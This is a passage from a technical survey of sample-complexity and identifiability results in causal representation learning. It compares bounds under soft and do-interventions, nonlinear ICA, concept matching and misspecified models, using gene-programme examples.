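The kernel bound also excludes the most familiar model, the Gaussian, because a bounded kernel can represent only bounded score functions and the Gaussian score, $-\Theta x$, is unbounded. But the more general theorems of Acartürk and colleagues apply to any consistent score estimator. In a Gaussian model, the learner can estimate the precision matrix $\Theta$ with an error of order $N^{-1/2}$, which reduces the fourth powers in the bound to squares. Lee and colleagues later obtained this square-root rate under do-interventions.

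### The smallest eigenvalue

The headline rates hide $\eta^*$, which enters both bounds to the fourth power. For Gaussian data,

$$R_k = (\Theta_k - \Theta_0)\,\Sigma_0\,(\Theta_k - \Theta_0),$$

where $\Sigma_0$ is the observational covariance matrix. Because the difference appears twice, a small eigenvalue of the difference becomes a much smaller eigenvalue of $R_k$. In the opening example, the smaller eigenvalue of $R_k$ is 0.0026 when the link has strength 0.2, and 0.00017 when it has strength 0.1. The table shows what halving the link strength does to the required sample size, if the other constants stay the same.

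| Calculation | Increase in required samples |
|---|---|
| Directly from the precision matrices | 16 times |
| General theorem, score error of order $N^{-1/2}$ | about 230 times |
| Kernel rate, score error of order $N^{-1/4}$ | about 53,000 times |

Much of the apparent cost of a weak link therefore comes from the method and its analysis, and not from the problem.

Acartürk and colleagues measured how the constants change with the number of variables. They simulated linear Gaussian models with three, five and ten latent variables and up to 15 observed ones, with about 316 to 100,000 samples per environment. They generated 100 models for each combination. The sizes of the score differences changed slowly with $d$, while $\eta^*$ fell exponentially. The orthogonality constant stayed flat because the simulation kept the mixing matrices well conditioned.

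For models like those in the simulation, this makes the bound exponential in the number of latent variables, even though its explicit dependence on $d$ looks moderate. If $\eta^*$ halved with each additional variable, $1/(\eta^*)^4$ would grow 16-fold. Going from three variables to ten would then multiply the bound by $16^7$, or about 268 million, not counting the explicit factor of $d^4$. With the precision-matrix rate, the multiplier would still be about 16,000.

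The theorems give only upper bounds, so they don't prove that the problem needs this many samples. The definition of $\eta^*$ is also pessimistic. For ten variables, it takes the minimum over 1,023 sums of matrices, while the first two algorithms examine only about a hundred. The third algorithm uses each $R_k$ on its own, so its guarantee needs only the smallest nonzero eigenvalue among $d$ matrices. A sharper analysis might give a much smaller bound, depending on how quickly the eigenvalues of the matrices these algorithms use shrink.

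The simulations estimated scores from the sample precision matrix, so they did not test the kernel bound. They did show that rank decisions are sensitive to score error. When the error was small, the share of correctly recovered graphs fell steadily as the logarithm of the error rose, and it levelled off at larger errors. Score estimation can be a serious obstacle even without weak links, as in the quadratic simulations of Varici and colleagues.

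### Nonlinear independent components

In *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Lyu and Fu (2022) gave a finite-sample result for nonlinear mixing, two years before the first bound for interventions. Their setting has an auxiliary signal $u$ and excludes causal links among the latent variables within an environment.

The learner trains a neural network to distinguish real pairs of an observation $x$ and its signal $u$ from pairs with a randomly drawn signal. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the output is $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$, and identifiability follows from the derivatives of this function. For $n$ samples, Lyu and Fu first bound the trained network's error. They then approximate the derivatives using differences between nearby values and bound the error this adds. Finally, they solve a slightly inaccurate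 system of linear equations for the quantities that should be zero.

Their measure of success is a vector $q_{jk}$ of cross-derivatives, $\partial^2 Z_i / \partial \hat Z_j \partial \hat Z_k$, for each pair of recovered variables. Its average squared length is at most of order

$$\frac{d\,e^{\alpha/2}}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt n} + \nu\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the loss that remains because no network of the chosen size can represent the true function, and $c$ depends on the network's size and the required confidence. The number $\sigma$ measures how differently the signal values affect the latent variables, and $\alpha$ is a limit on the network's output.

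If the network were flexible enough to make $\nu$ negligible, the squared length would fall as $n^{-1/4}$ and the length as $n^{-1/8}$, so halving the length would take 256 times as much data. A fixed network has $\nu > 0$, so beyond some point more data stop improving the bound. The constant is also a problem because Lyu and Fu use a value of $\alpha$ that grows at least in proportion to $d$, which makes $e^{\alpha/2}$ exponential in the number of latent variables.

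The cross-derivatives are not quite a sufficient measure, because they can all be zero when a true variable depends on more than one recovered variable, as in $Z_1 = \hat Z_1 + \hat Z_2$. Lyu and Fu state that this cannot happen. The linear system in their proof also contains products of first derivatives, which are all zero only if there is no such mixture, so a bound on the full solution would cover this case.

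Besides the observed signal, the theorem assumes $2d+1$ sufficiently different signal values, as many observed variables as latent ones, an invertible learned map and a training procedure that finds the best possible network. The experiments support the trade-off between too simple and too complex a network, but they do not test the rate. With two latent variables and either 5,000 or 10,000 samples, recovery improved as the layers widened from 4 to 64 units, then worsened as they widened further.

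Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, announces a far better rate for the same kind of method. It states that the required number of samples is

$$n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 \rho}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is one minus the average correlation between recovered and true variables. The diversity $\rho$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the latent distributions for any two signal values. Halving the error would take only four times as much data, and the formula claims to be a lower bound as well as an upper one.

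The proof does not establish this. It bounds the excess loss $L$, the amount by which the trained network falls short of the best one, with an inequality of the form

$$L \le \sqrt{\frac{C L}{n}} + 2C_0\sqrt{\frac dn} + \cdots$$

and concludes that $L$ is of order $d/n$. But the second term alone allows $L$ to be of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Converting the loss into identification error takes a further square root, so this argument would give $n$ proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. Jiang attributes that slower rate to older proof techniques.

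The diversity condition is a more basic problem. Gaussian variables whose means change while their variances stay fixed have $\rho > 0$, so by the theorem they can be recovered from finitely many samples, but Khemakhem and colleagues' analysis implies that no amount of data is enough. The proof of the lower bound uses Gaussians of this kind.

The experiments do not support the rate either. Jiang tried 15 training configurations with ten latent variables and 500 to 10,000 samples. The theory predicts that the error falls as $n^{-0.5}$, which would make it about 4.5 times smaller over this range. In the best configuration it fell as $n^{-0.0014}$, or by less than half a per cent. Jiang attributes this to imperfect optimisation, and the error did fall from 0.58 to 0.51 when training started near the true solution. According to one experiment, an error of 0.10 requires 5,000 samples, but in another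 with the same number of samples, dimension and diversity, the errors were between 0.53 and 0.65. The formula is therefore not a good basis for planning an experiment.

### Matching recovered variables to known concepts

Even a perfect method returns its variables in an arbitrary order and without names. To find out which one represents stress, a biologist would have to score some cells for stress by hand and compare the scores with each variable. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, calculate how many labelled examples this takes.

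They assume that another method has already recovered the variables perfectly, up to order and a separate transformation of each variable. They describe each recovered variable with $m$ features, such as its value and its square, and model each labelled concept as a linear combination of these features plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the features of one variable should matter for each concept. Their regression method, the group lasso, penalises the use of additional variables, and the learner matches each concept to the variable with the largest coefficients. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the coefficients are accurate to within $\epsilon$ if the number of labelled examples is at least

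$$n = \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\big(m + \sqrt{8m\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\big)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

To match the concepts correctly, it is enough for $\epsilon$ to be just under half the size of the true coefficients.

The constant $c$ depends on how strongly the recovered variables are correlated. If no correlation exceeds 1/28, $c \approx 4.4$. With this value, one feature per variable, a true coefficient of 1, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, about 2,500 labels are enough to match ten concepts. For 100 concepts, the number rises only to about 3,500.

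The theorem requires every correlation to be below 1/14, but causally linked variables will often be more strongly correlated than that. The method still worked in simulations that violated this condition. Fokkema and colleagues also give a kernel version that allows more general transformations, but they prove only that it finds the right matching as the number of labels goes to infinity.

The phrase "without interventions" in the title refers to the matching step. The method that recovered the variables may still have needed interventions, time series or an auxiliary signal, and the experiments show how much the results depend on that method. The table gives results for the linear matching method on simulated time series with ten latent variables, using representations learned by two different neural networks.

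| Representation | Share mismatched, 20 labels | Share mismatched, 1,000 labels | Variation explained ($R^2$), 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| iVAE | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

With 10,000 labels, every variable from the second network had the right name, but on average each explained only 28% of the variation in its concept, and more labels could not fix this because the representation itself was poor.

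### Discrete latent variables from observational data

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) avoids interventions by assuming that the latent variables are discrete. In the simplest version, each one is either on or off, such as a gene programme that is active or inactive, or a skill that a student has or hasn't mastered. Each observed variable depends on some of the latent variables, and the observed variables are independent of one another given the latent ones.

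Discrete latent variables avoid the continuous rotations that make Gaussian ones ambiguous. Three on-off variables have eight joint states. The proof first shows that the data determine each state's probability and effect but not its label, which leaves $8! = 40{,}320$ possible labellings. A condition on the measurement graph, which links latent to observed variables, reduces these to 48, which differ only in the order of the three variables and in which state of each is called "on". Requiring that the "on" state raises the response eliminates the on-off swaps, leaving only the six possible orders.

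The measurement graph must satisfy two conditions:

- Each latent variable affects at least three observed variables, arranged so that the learner can form two complete sets of $d$ measurements and still have another measurement of every latent variable. The measurements do not have to be pure children and may depend on other latent variables as well.
- The set of observed variables that one latent variable affects never contains the whole set for another. If every gene that responds to arrest also responds directly to stress, this condition fails.

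The theorem also assumes that every joint state has positive probability and that the latent variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies. The learner knows the number of latent variables and the type of distribution for each observed variable. Identifiability then holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. Without interventions, some edges can remain undirected.

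The estimation method first fits the probabilities and measurement effects by penalised maximum likelihood, then draws a synthetic sample of latent states from the fitted model, and finally searches for a causal graph that explains the synthetic sample. If the maximum of the likelihood is unique up to relabelling and well behaved, the parameter error is of order $n^{-1/2}$, and the probability of a wrong measurement graph tends to zero.

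The synthetic sample size $m$ has to be in proportion to the real sample size $n$. The fitted probabilities are slightly wrong, and a huge synthetic sample would make these errors look like real causal links. With a standard scoring rule, a false link created by errors of order $n^{-1/2}$ improves the score by roughly $m/n$, while the penalty for an extra arrow grows only with $\log m$. Zhang and colleagues give ranges for $m$ in which the search finds the right graph as $n$ grows, except for the edges left undirected.

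The $n^{-1/2}$ rate is asymptotic, so it doesn't give an explicit sample size for a given accuracy and confidence, and the constant may grow quickly with $d$. Ten on-off variables have 1,024 joint states and twenty have over a million, and each state has a probability to estimate. Sampling the states during computation avoids summing over all of them, but it doesn't make rare states easier to observe in the data.

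The table compares how much more data each result calls for when the learner wants half the error.

| Work | Increase in data to halve the error | What the result takes as known or given |
|---|---|---|
| Acartürk and colleagues | 16 times | linear mixing; one soft intervention per variable; scores that the kernel can represent |
| Lyu and Fu | 256 times, until the network's own limits dominate | observed signal with $2d+1$ varied values; no causal links given the signal; perfect training |
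| Jiang | 4 times claimed, but not established | observed signal; no causal links given the signal |
| Fokkema and colleagues | 4 times as many labels | variables already recovered; weak correlations |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 times, for large enough samples | discrete latent variables; their number; type of distribution for each measurement |

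## A logarithmic number of environments with finite samples

Before 2026, a logarithmic number of environments was known to be enough only with unlimited data, and the finite-sample guarantees for interventions required one environment per latent variable. Lee and colleagues proved that a logarithmic number is enough to recover the mixing matrix, the unknown intervention targets and the exact latent causal graph, and they bounded the error for a given number of samples. For 100 gene programmes, an experiment can use nine interventional dishes instead of 100.

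The price is in the interventions. Each one must hold its targets exactly constant, and the measurements must have no error.

### The assumptions

Lee and colleagues use the linear model $Z = A^{\top}Z + \nu$, $X = BZ$ and assume the following:

- Each interventional environment is a do-intervention on a set of latent variables. The learner does not know the sets.
- The targets form a strongly separating system, so every variable is free in some environment that fixes any given other one.
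- There are two observational data sets with the same causal weights but different noise variances.
- No column of $B$ is too close to a combination of the other columns.

The third assumption is stronger than it looks. It requires the ratio between the two noise variances to be different for every variable, so doubling every variance would not satisfy it, and at most one variable can keep its old variance. The second "observational" data set therefore amounts to a soft intervention on at least $d-1$ variables. A laboratory would have to find a change in conditions that alters the random variation of nearly every programme without altering how the programmes influence one another.

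In return, the method uses only covariances, so the noise can be Gaussian, non-Gaussian or a mixture of both.

### Six variables and four environments

Four environments can strongly separate six variables. Give each variable a different pair of environments, and let those two fix it.

| Environment | Variables it fixes | Variables it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $Z_1, Z_2, Z_3$ | $Z_4, Z_5, Z_6$ |
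| 2 | $Z_1, Z_4, Z_5$ | $Z_2, Z_3, Z_6$ |
| 3 | $Z_2, Z_4, Z_6$ | $Z_1, Z_3, Z_5$ |
| 4 | $Z_3, Z_5, Z_6$ | $Z_1, Z_2, Z_4$ |

For example, $Z_4$ has the label $\{2,3\}$. It is the only variable that environments 1 and 4 both leave free.

A fixed variable adds the same amount to the measurements of every cell, so it contributes nothing to their covariance. In environment 1, the covariance matrix of $X$ is

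$$\Sigma_X^{(1)} = B_{456}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_4, Z_5, Z_6)\,B_{456}^{\top},$$

where $B_{456}$ contains only the columns $b_4$, $b_5$ and $b_6$. The column space of this matrix is the three-dimensional space that those columns span. In environment 4, the column space is the span of $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_4$. Because the six columns of $B$ are linearly independent, the two spaces share only the multiples of $b_4$. The learner has found how every gene responds to $Z_4$, up to scale, although no environment isolates that variable.

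The learner isn't given the table but can reconstruct it from the environments' column spaces. For a set $T$ of environments, let $g(T)$ be the dimension of the intersection of their column spaces, which equals the number of variables that every environment in $T$ leaves free. Here $g$ is 3 for each environment, 1 for each pair and 0 for any three. The only arrangement that fits these values has six variables, each free in a different pair of environments. The names $Z_1$ to $Z_6$ remain arbitrary.

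Larger designs have many more sets $T$, but Lee and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the targets in polynomial time. One way to do it is to build up $T$ one environment at a time:

1. Start with no environments, so that all $d$ variables count as free.
2. Add an environment if the enlarged set still leaves free at least one variable that the learner has not yet found. The learner checks this by comparing $g(T)$ with the number of known variables that are free throughout $T$.
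3. When no more environments qualify, $T$ contains exactly the environments that leave one new variable free, and the shared space is that variable's column of $B$.
4. Record the variable and start again.

This takes at most $dK$ dimension calculations. Strong separation guarantees that the space in step 3 is one-dimensional, because no other variable is free in all the same environments.

Once the learner has $B$, it can compute $Z$ from $X$ up to order and scale. None of this requires linear causal relations. The graph does, and it comes from the two observational data sets. Let $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ be the covariance matrices of the recovered latent variables in the two. The learner solves the generalized eigenvalue problem

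$$\Sigma_1 t = \lambda\,\Sigma_2 t.$$

Each solution $t$ gives the weights that combine the latent variables into one noise term, and $\lambda$ is the ratio of that term's two variances.

Suppose arrest depends on stress, $Z_2 = 0.5Z_1 + \nu_2$. Both noise terms have variance 1 in the first data set, and the noise in stress has variance 2 in the second. Then

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.25 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

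For $\lambda = 1/2$ the solution is $(1, 0)$, so $Z_1$ is a noise term and has no parents. For $\lambda = 1$ it is $(-0.5, 1)$, so $Z_2 - 0.5Z_1$ is the noise in arrest. The nonzero first entry corresponds to an arrow from stress to arrest with weight $0.5$. If both noise variances had doubled, $\Sigma_2$ would be $2\Sigma_1$ and every vector would be a solution.

The learner has effectively observed the latent variables by this stage, so if at most one noise term were Gaussian, independent component analysis could find their graph from a single observational data set.

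### How many environments a laboratory needs

By Sperner's theorem, eight environments can strongly separate at most 70 variables and nine at most 126, so 100 variables need nine.

A laboratory that doesn't know which programmes its drugs affect cannot follow such a design. Lee and colleagues state that the targets do not need careful design in advance, and random targets do work if there are enough of them. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each environment fixes each variable. For a given ordered pair of variables, an environment fixes the first and leaves the second free with probability 1/4. The chance that none of $K$ environments does so is $(3/4)^K$. There are $d(d-1)$ ordered pairs, so the probability that the design fails is at most

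$$d(d-1)\left(\tfrac34\right)^K.$$

For 100 variables, this falls below 5% at 43 environments.

| Latent variables | One target per environment | Best design | Coin flips, 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 13 | 59 |

These counts leave out the observational data sets. Up to 35 variables, coin flips need more environments than single-node interventions do.

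The coin also has to be close to fair. If each environment fixes each variable with probability 1/10, it separates a given ordered pair with probability only 0.09, and 100 variables need 130 environments. If a shared off-target effect means that every drug that fixes arrest also fixes ribosome production, the system is not strongly separating, however many drugs the laboratory tries.

Careful design helps with small target sets too, but it cannot keep the count logarithmic. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (2022) quotes a construction that Shanmugam and colleagues published in 2015 for strongly separating systems with at most $M$ targets per environment. It needs no more than

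$$\left\lceil \tfrac{d}{M} \right\rceil \left\lceil \log_{\lceil d/M \rceil} d \right\rceil$$

environments. For 100 variables and ten targets each, that is 20. The design works like the two-digit labelling of 64 observed variables, except that the digit 0 now needs environments too.

A design for 100 programmes with ten targets per environment needs at least 20 environments. If only one environment fixes a variable, that variable must be its sole target, since otherwise nothing would separate it from the other targets. Every other variable must be a target in at least two environments. So the number of environments $K$ is at least $2d/M$ when the limit on targets per environment, $M$, is 2 or more. If $M$ is fixed, $K$ therefore grows in proportion to $d$. A logarithmic count requires interventions that fix a large share of all the variables. In a nine-environment design for 100 programmes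 that fixes each programme four times, each dish must hold about 44 programmes constant, which is far from what a biologist would call a targeted perturbation.

### Reconciling the lower bounds

Using nine environments for 100 variables is consistent with the theorem of Squires and colleagues that $d$ interventions are necessary in the worst case. Their proof shows only that interventions must reach every variable, which takes $d$ environments if each intervention has one target. Interventions with several targets can do this in fewer environments, as in the table above, where four environments reach all six variables twice.

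Leyes Carreno et al. and Buchholz et al. both derive their lower bounds of $d$ from Squires et al., so these bounds also apply only to single-node interventions.

Reaching every variable is not enough, though. Extending the substitution from the single-node case shows what is. Suppose every environment that fixes $Z_i$ also fixes $Z_j$, and $Z_j$ is not downstream of $Z_i$. Let

$$W_i = Z_i + cZ_j$$

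for any number $c$. Whenever an environment fixes $Z_i$, it fixes $Z_j$ too, so $W_i$ is constant, just as an intervention on it would require. When $Z_i$ is free, $W_i$ follows a linear equation with the same noise term and an extra contribution of $c$ from $Z_j$. The children of $Z_i$ can absorb the change through their arrows from $Z_j$, and the mixing matrix can absorb it in the column for $Z_j$. The rival model then produces exactly the same measurements in every environment, including both observational ones, usually with a different graph.

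If the latent graph has no arrows, no variable is downstream of another, and this argument applies to every ordered pair that the environments fail to separate. The learner does not know the graph in advance, so it needs strong separation to cover this case. Sperner's count is therefore the exact minimum in the worst case for do-interventions in this model, and no set of eight environments works for every graph on 100 variables. The single-node bound is a special case, because when each environment has one target, a system is strongly separating only if it targets every variable.

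Lee and colleagues say that their number of environments matches the known lower bound. The bound of about $\log_2 d$ by Eberhardt and colleagues has the right size, but it is an awkward basis for this claim because it is for finding a graph among observed variables from independence tests. In the model of Lee and colleagues, the two observational data sets would already determine the graph if the latent variables were observed. The do-interventions are needed to find $B$. The substitution above supplies the missing argument and gives a slightly higher minimum, nine instead of seven for 100 variables.

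Bing and colleagues had already shown that strongly separating do-interventions identify the latent variables with unlimited data. Lee and colleagues also identify the intervention targets and the causal graph, and they give error bounds for finite samples.

Perfect interventions do not work in the same way because they leave their targets random. A target that still varies keeps its column in the covariance matrix, so every environment has the same $d$-dimensional column space and $g(T) = d$ for every set $T$. The intersections therefore contain no information about the targets or the individual columns. This is consistent with the counterexample of Varici and colleagues, in which data from one perfect intervention on each of two variables, with no observational environment, also fit a model with unlinked variables.

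That counterexample and the graph step above rely on the same algebra. Two covariance matrices nearly always have one set of directions, up to scale, that makes both diagonal. If the causal weights are the same in both data sets, those directions are the true noise terms. If one data set comes from an intervention that cuts an arrow, the directions can be meaningless mixtures. The substitution does not rule out a logarithmic number of perfect interventions combined with observational data, because $W_i$ would still depend on $Z_j$ after a perfect intervention on both.

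### The error bounds

With finite samples, the learner replaces each covariance matrix with its estimate. To count shared dimensions, Lee and colleagues multiply the projections onto the estimated column spaces and look at the eigenvalues of the product times its transpose. A direction that all the spaces share keeps its full length under every projection and gives an eigenvalue of 1, while any other direction shrinks. If two environments each leave one variable free and the two columns are 10 degrees apart, the eigenvalue is $\cos^2 10^\circ$, or about 0.97. The learner must choose a threshold between such values and 1, so nearly parallel columns are hard to tell apart.

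Let $n$ be the total number of samples, and $r$ the largest number of variables that any environment leaves free. In the simplest form of the theorem, which treats the covariances of the latent variables and the conditioning of $B$ as well behaved, the typical error in a column of $B$ is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}},$$

up to the scale of the column. The estimated graph is exactly right if the smallest nonzero causal weight satisfies

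$$a_{\min} \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{d^2\log(pn)}{n}}.$$

Both guarantees and the recovery of all the intervention targets hold with probability at least $1 - 1/(pn)$. The symbol $\gtrsim$ hides a constant that the theorem does not specify.

If the constant is 1, detecting a weight of 0.2 with ten latent variables and 5,000 genes would take about 48,000 cells in total, and detecting a weight of 0.1 would take about 208,000. With 100 latent variables, detecting a weight of 0.2 would take about 6 million cells. These figures show how the requirement grows, but a laboratory could not use them to plan an experiment.

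The number of environments is missing from both formulas. Lee and colleagues assume that each environment has about $n/K$ samples, and it is this smaller number that determines how accurate each covariance matrix is. Substituting it into the usual error for a covariance matrix gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{rK\log(pn)}{n}}$$

for the columns of $B$. When $K$ is logarithmic in $d$, the correction is small. It matters more when comparing designs. For 100 variables, $rK$ is about 500 with nine environments and 9,900 with single-node interventions, so by this bound the nine-environment design needs only about a twentieth as many cells in total.

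The conditioning of $B$ has a much larger effect. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $B^{\top}B$. It is 1 when the columns are orthogonal and equally long, and it grows as they become harder to distinguish. The theorem assumes

$$\frac1\kappa \gtrsim \left(\Big(\frac{\lambda^+}{\lambda^-}\Big)^2\,\frac{dr\log(pn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $\lambda^+$ and $\lambda^-$ are the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrices of $X$ over all environments. This lets $B$ become worse conditioned as the sample grows. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional factor analysis often assumes a bounded $\kappa$, and that a matrix with random independent entries satisfies this with high probability.

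In the full theorem, the smallest detectable weight is also proportional to

$$a_{\max}\sqrt{m}\;\kappa\left(\frac{\lambda^+}{\lambda^-}\right)^3,$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the largest causal weight and $m$ is the largest number of parents of any variable. The ratio $\lambda^+/\lambda^-$ can itself be as large as $\kappa$, even if the latent variables are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The detectable weight can then grow as $\kappa^4$ and the required sample size as $\kappa^8$, so doubling $\kappa$ would multiply the number of cells by 256. For the two-variable mixing matrix in the example from Squires and colleagues, $\kappa$ is already about 40.

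The formula has no term for how much the noise ratios differ between variables, although this must matter in practice. If two ratios are almost equal, a small error in the covariances can rotate the corresponding eigenvectors by a large angle, which adds or removes arrows in the estimated graph.

The table compares this result with the earlier bound by Acartürk and colleagues.

| | Acartürk and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
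|---|---|---|
| Interventions | soft, one target each | do, many targets each |
| Interventional environments for 100 variables | 100 | 9 with the best design |
| Observational data sets | 1 | 2, with different noise variances |
| Causal relations | almost any | linear, for the graph |
| Recovered variables | mixed with parents | up to order and scale |
| Recovered graph | transitive closure | exact |
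| Data needed to halve the error | 16 times | about 4 times |

Lee and colleagues guarantee more from fewer environments and at a faster rate, but for a different problem. Each of their do-interventions removes a whole dimension from the data, whereas a soft intervention may change a mechanism only slightly, so the learner has to detect a small eigenvalue. The faster rate also comes partly from using covariances instead of general score estimates.

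### How much sampling error there really is

Under the stated assumptions, the bound for $B$ is far too loose. If $X = BZ$ exactly and an environment leaves $r$ variables free, then every cell in that dish lies in the same $r$-dimensional space, apart from a constant shift. With continuous noise, any $r+1$ cells determine that space exactly with probability one. More cells would improve the estimated covariance matrix but not its column space, which is already correct.

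The method finds the targets and the columns of $B$ from the column spaces alone, so it recovers both without error from a few cells. Ten variables need five environments, each leaving six variables free. Seven cells per environment are enough, or 35 in all. Even with 48,000 cells, the published bound with its constant set to 1 would allow an error of about 5% in each column.

The learner then knows the latent variables exactly, up to order and scale, so only the graph has sampling error. The graph's accuracy depends on the number of cells in the two observational dishes and on how different the noise ratios are. The conditioning of $B$ no longer matters, apart from rounding errors in the computer. A laboratory whose experiment met the assumptions should put nearly all its cells into the observational dishes, whereas the theorem assumes that every data set is about the same size.

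An algorithm that ignores this structure can need far more data. Bing and colleagues simulated noise-free data in which each environment fixed every latent variable except one. Any two cells in such an environment differ by a multiple of a single column of $B$, so two cells are enough to find that column. Their method instead searched for the mixing by gradient descent on a smooth approximation to the number of nonzero variances. With six latent variables, it needed about 100,000 samples per environment to separate them and 200,000 for perfect results. It also worked with up to 30 variables.

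### When a fixed variable still varies

This exactness requires measurements without noise. If every gene has its own measurement error, the covariance matrix has full rank $p$ in every environment, so all the column spaces are the same and always share $p$ dimensions. The learner must first decide how many of the eigenvalues are signal. The theorem does not cover this step, since it assumes the nonzero eigenvalues are the ones that come from free variables.

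Measurement noise alone may be manageable when many genes respond to each programme. Suppose 100 of 5,000 genes respond to a programme, each with a signal as large as its noise. The programme adds an eigenvalue of about 100 times the noise variance of one gene. In a dish of 1,000 cells, pure noise produces eigenvalues of up to $(1+\sqrt5)^2$, or about 10.5 times that variance, so a threshold between the two would separate the programme from the noise. But if the noise differs between genes, the leading eigenvectors tilt away from the true column space, and the learner needs factor analysis to correct for this.

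An incomplete intervention is a more serious problem. Suppose a treatment is meant to silence arrest but only reduces it to 30% of its usual level in every cell. Arrest depends on stress, $Z_2 = Z_1 + \nu_2$, both noise terms have variance 1, and the two columns of $B$ are orthogonal and of length 1. The covariance matrix in the treated dish, written in the directions of the two columns, is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.18 \end{bmatrix}.$$

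Its eigenvalues are about 1.10 and 0.08. A learner that treats the smaller one as zero correctly concludes that the environment targets one variable. But the direction it keeps, which should be the column for stress, is off by 18 degrees because the remaining arrest still varies with stress. Sampling more cells would make the learner more certain of this direction without correcting the error.

The error also makes the count of shared dimensions unreliable. In another dish where arrest is exactly constant, the learner would find the true column for stress. Comparing the two dishes gives an eigenvalue of $\cos^2 18^\circ$, or about 0.90, where exact interventions would give 1. The learner would need a threshold below 0.90 to treat the two directions as one variable, but it would then do the same to any two different variables whose columns are less than 18 degrees apart.

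Such errors are more likely in a design with many targets. In the nine-environment design for 100 programmes, every column of $B$ comes from the intersection of about five column spaces, and each of those spaces is correct only if about 44 programmes are exactly constant. Lee and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how much residual variation their method tolerates or how well a laboratory could choose the thresholds.

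## What happens when the assumptions fail: misspecified models and real data

Experiments can violate a theorem's assumptions in several ways. An intervention may leave some variation in its target, and a mutation may change more than one latent variable. Measurements contain noise, and no real mixing function is exactly linear or polynomial. A few theorists have studied how much of a guarantee still holds when an assumption is slightly violated, and a few groups have tried the methods on real measurements.

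### When a tiny violation removes the guarantee

*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that some identifiability theorems fail if their assumptions are violated even slightly. These theorems restrict the mixing function to a class such as the polynomials or the piecewise linear functions. Without the restriction, a quite different mixing function would fit the data equally well. The restriction excludes that function, but the class still contains arbitrarily close approximations to it.

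Suppose two gene programmes are independent standard Gaussians, and each cell's pair of values is rotated about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This mixes the programmes without changing their joint distribution. The theorem of Kivva and colleagues excludes this rotation because it is not piecewise linear. But a piecewise linear function with enough pieces can approximate it almost perfectly, and the theorem covers that function. With unlimited data, the learner could distinguish the approximation from no mixing, but for any finite number of cells, some approximation is close enough to make the two indistinguishable. So although the theorem requires no interventions, no finite sample size is enough for every mixing function it allows.

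Buchholz and Schölkopf started a variational autoencoder at the correct answer and trained it on data of this kind. Training moved it to a simple rotation of the data.

The argument also applies to polynomial mixing, as in Ahuja and colleagues' work. It does not apply to linear mixing, because linear functions cannot approximate arbitrary curves. It also does not apply to theorems that leave the mixing function unrestricted, although those still assume noiseless measurements.

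### Nearly isometric mixing

Buchholz and Schölkopf also found that a small violation does only a little damage when the mixing function is a local isometry, which preserves lengths and angles for small changes in the latent variables. In the linear case, this means the columns of $B$ are orthogonal and have length 1. They argue that such functions are plausible when there are many observed variables, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. For 5,000 genes, the cosine between two random response vectors is typically about 0.014. Real programmes may share many genes, though, so a laboratory could not assume that their response vectors are nearly orthogonal.

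Let $\Theta(f)$ measure how far the mixing function $f$ is from a local isometry, averaged over the latent space. The learner proceeds in two steps:

1. Among all models that reproduce the data, choose the one closest to a local isometry. By a theorem from the study of elastic materials, a map that nearly rotates every small region must nearly rotate the whole. The recovered variables are therefore a rotation of the true ones, plus an error of order $\Theta(f)$.
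2. Apply linear independent component analysis to undo the rotation. A small nonlinearity left over from the first step does little harm.

The average correlation between the recovered and true variables is then at least

$$1 - C\,\Theta(f)^2$$

if $\Theta(f)$ is small enough. Halving the violation cuts the guaranteed shortfall to a quarter, but the constant $C$ is unknown.

The second step requires independent, non-Gaussian latent variables, so the full result excludes causal links between them. The first step allows such links, provided the variables have a bounded range and their density never gets close to zero within that range. Buchholz and Schölkopf suggest following the first step with a method for linear mixing, such as that of Squires and colleagues, but they do not prove that such a method would work despite the remaining nonlinearity. The theory also assumes unlimited data, and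 the optimisation in the first step is difficult in practice.

### Noise that depends on the latent variables

If stressed cells yield less RNA, the measurement error in every gene depends on stress. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies noise of this kind in a single data set. In its chest X-ray example, the latent variable is the state of a patient's lung cancer. The cancer may affect how deeply the patient breathes in, which alters many regions of the image at once.

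Earlier results split the observed variables into three blocks and assume that the blocks are independent given the latent variables. The shared effect of breathing violates this. The consequences are easiest to see when the latent variable has a few discrete states. With independent blocks, the learner can compute a matrix from the data with one eigenvalue per state, equal to the probability of a particular observation in that state. Dependence between the blocks changes the matrix by some amount $\delta$, which moves each eigenvalue by at most $\kappa\delta$. Here $\kappa$ measures how hard it is to tell the states apart from the first block. The states remain distinguishable if, roughly,

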